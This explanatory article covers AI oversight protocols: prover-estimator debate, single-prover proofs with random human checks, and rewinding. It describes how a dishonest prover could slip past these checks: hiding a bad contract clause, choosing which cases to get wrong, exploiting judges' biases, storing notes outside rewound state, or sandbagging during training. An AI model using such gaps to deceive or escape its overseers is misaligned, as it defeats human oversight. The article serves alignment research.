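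Another commenter asked what happens if the prover can locate the flaw and the estimator can't. Irving replied that the theory assumes two models with similar abilities, such as two copies of the same model. If the prover is stronger or very different, it may make arguments that the estimator can't defend against.

### A first attempt at training

Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, trained language models to play both roles. The models debated multiple-choice questions from the QuALITY dataset about passages several thousand words long. The researchers trained the models for both roles from the same Llama model with 1 billion parameters, and later tried versions with 3 billion and 8 billion. Larger models, GPT-5 mini and Gemini Flash 2.0, stood in for the human judge.

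Training ran for up to 100 rounds. In each round, the researchers adjusted the estimator to lower its Brier score on subclaims the judge had labelled. Every fifth round, they also updated the prover by reinforcement learning.

Neither the estimator nor the prover learned much. The smallest estimator's accuracy stayed around 0.6, and its Brier score fluctuated without steadily improving. The prover's average reward was mostly negative, and its behavior hardly changed from the starting model's. The larger models did no better. In a sample debate from the 3-billion-parameter model, the subclaims drifted from the original claim, and the estimator gave probabilities near 0.5 throughout, although it could read the passage. Training the 8-billion-parameter model for 120 rounds took four days.

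Guan and Hou conclude that there is a structural mismatch between the protocol's incentives and what reinforcement learning can achieve. Their evidence is too thin to support this, because the models were small, the debates were shallow, and the prover barely changed, so we can't tell where the incentives would lead it. They also didn't test hidden flaws, the problem the protocol is meant to solve. The experiment does show that we can't take for granted that a model will write subclaims that follow from a claim, whereas the theorem assumes a valid way of splitting claims.

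### Proofs with a single prover

Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, object that debate needs two equally able models, one of which argues for the truth. Their protocols instead use a single untrusted prover, which has to convince a simple checking program that can consult a person a few times.

The method applies to calculations that use many human judgements, such as counting how many of 6,000 studies support a drug. The prover commits to all 6,000 judgements and uses methods from cryptography and complexity theory to prove that they lead to the result it claims. The checker then picks a few of the judgements at random and asks a person whether those are right.

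This works if the result is robust, meaning it stays the same when a small fraction ε of the judgements change. Suppose 4,000 of the studies support the drug and the prover claims that most don't. The prover has to misreport more than 1,000 studies, or a sixth of the list, and 17 random checks have about a 95% chance of catching at least one. In general, the number of checks needed is proportional to 1/ε.

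No protocol of this kind can be efficient without a condition like this. Chen and colleagues cite a proof of this by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan. The idea is that if a result depends on every judgement being right, the checker has to check them all.

That limits one of Chen and colleagues' own examples, a legal contract in which every passage has to be correct. In a contract with 10,000 clauses, a prover can hide a bad clause by misreporting one judgement. They suggest that redundancy, such as taking the majority of several people's judgements, can make many tasks robust, but it wouldn't help much here. With three people per clause, the prover would have to misreport two of 30,000 judgements, and finding those two by random checks would take more work than reading the contract once.

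They also cover the case where a polynomial of low degree can describe the source of answers. A database can be converted to this form, and the checker then needs only one query. Human judgement has no known description of this kind.

*Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) reduces the computation the proofs require by having the supervisor save and restore a model's state. The checker asks the prover about one entry in its list, restores the earlier state and asks about another. The prover has no memory of the other questions, so it can't adjust its answers to fit them. This removes the need for cryptography, but fails if the prover can store notes somewhere that the supervisor doesn't restore.

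The protocol was tested on calculations that made up to 67 million queries to an image classifier. The checker needed a median of about 76 queries, with a chance of error below one in a trillion. After a one-time setup, checking the largest calculation took an eighth of the time needed to run it. By the same arithmetic as for the drug studies, 76 checks can make the chance of error that low only if a false result requires about 30% of the answers to be wrong, so these calculations were presumably very robust.

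| | Prover-estimator debate | Single-prover proofs for robust calculations |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Two with similar abilities | One, which may be dishonest |
| What the argument needs | Stability, and a prover that can answer every subclaim | A fully specified calculation with a robust result |
| If that condition fails | An honest prover may earn too little | A false result may pass |
| What the guarantee covers | The average over a stated set of cases | Each case with a robust result |
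| Human judgements | One per debate, over many debates | About 1/ε per case, or more in some versions |

The third row seems the most important for a supervisor who can't tell whether the condition holds. A single-prover proof is unsafe if the supervisor wrongly believes the result is robust, whereas a fragile argument makes debate less useful.

*Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) shows that a debate can be reduced to a single-prover argument with the same guarantees if the debate's honest opponent is efficient. However, that result covers debates that must catch every cheating prover, while prover-estimator debate has a weaker guarantee about averages.

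### Patterns only the prover can see

Prover-estimator debate can extend the supervisor's tests to patterns that the supervisor would never have thought of. In the ten-feature example, if the estimator gives every answer 0.7, a prover that has learned the pattern can output "too low" for the answers with a true probability of 0.9 and "too high" for those at 0.5, and earn an average of 0.2 each time. Training would then push the estimator towards 0.9 and 0.5, even if the supervisor never learned why.

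This depends on the prover using what it has learned. A model may hold back its best answers during training so that training doesn't reinforce them, which UK AISI lists as an open problem. If the prover never acts on the pattern, nothing in training pushes the estimator to learn it, and the supervisor is no better off than before.

The guarantee is also an average over a stated distribution of cases. In the 95% example above, the prover may still be wrong in 5% of cases, and the theorem doesn't stop a capable prover from choosing which ones. Brown-Cohen and colleagues believe that some averaging is necessary but haven't proved it. The guarantee may no longer hold if people later ask different kinds of questions.

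### When the human judge is wrong

Both kinds of protocol treat human judgement as correct. If people reliably misjudge some claims, a prover can steer the debate towards those claims. An estimator that states the truth then loses in the last round, so training would teach it to predict the mistake. A commenter on the announcement pointed out that even an estimator that matches every human judgement may lose for being inconsistent, because people's judgements of a claim and of its parts can contradict each other. Irving acknowledged that this is a serious problem and gave the example of judges who are too optimistic about new safety methods. That optimism is worrying because many organizations plan to use such protocols to supervise automated safety research.

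Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, tested how easily rhetoric can mislead a judge. They showed 369 people debates about detective mysteries with known culprits. The debates came from a set of 68 dialogues written by a language model, and in some of them one side used tactics such as anchoring or excessive length. Taken together, the tactics significantly shifted verdicts towards the side that used them. These people judged whole debates, whereas the judge in the last round of prover-estimator debate assesses one narrow claim, which may be harder to distort.

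*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) allows for human error by including a limit on how often a person carries out a check incorrectly in its guarantees. Someone still has to measure that rate for each use. Robust calculations can also tolerate some mistakes. In the drug example, people could misjudge almost 1,000 of the 6,000 studies, no matter which ones, without changing the result. But a bias shared by all the judges, such as trusting any study from a famous hospital, could easily affect more studies than that.
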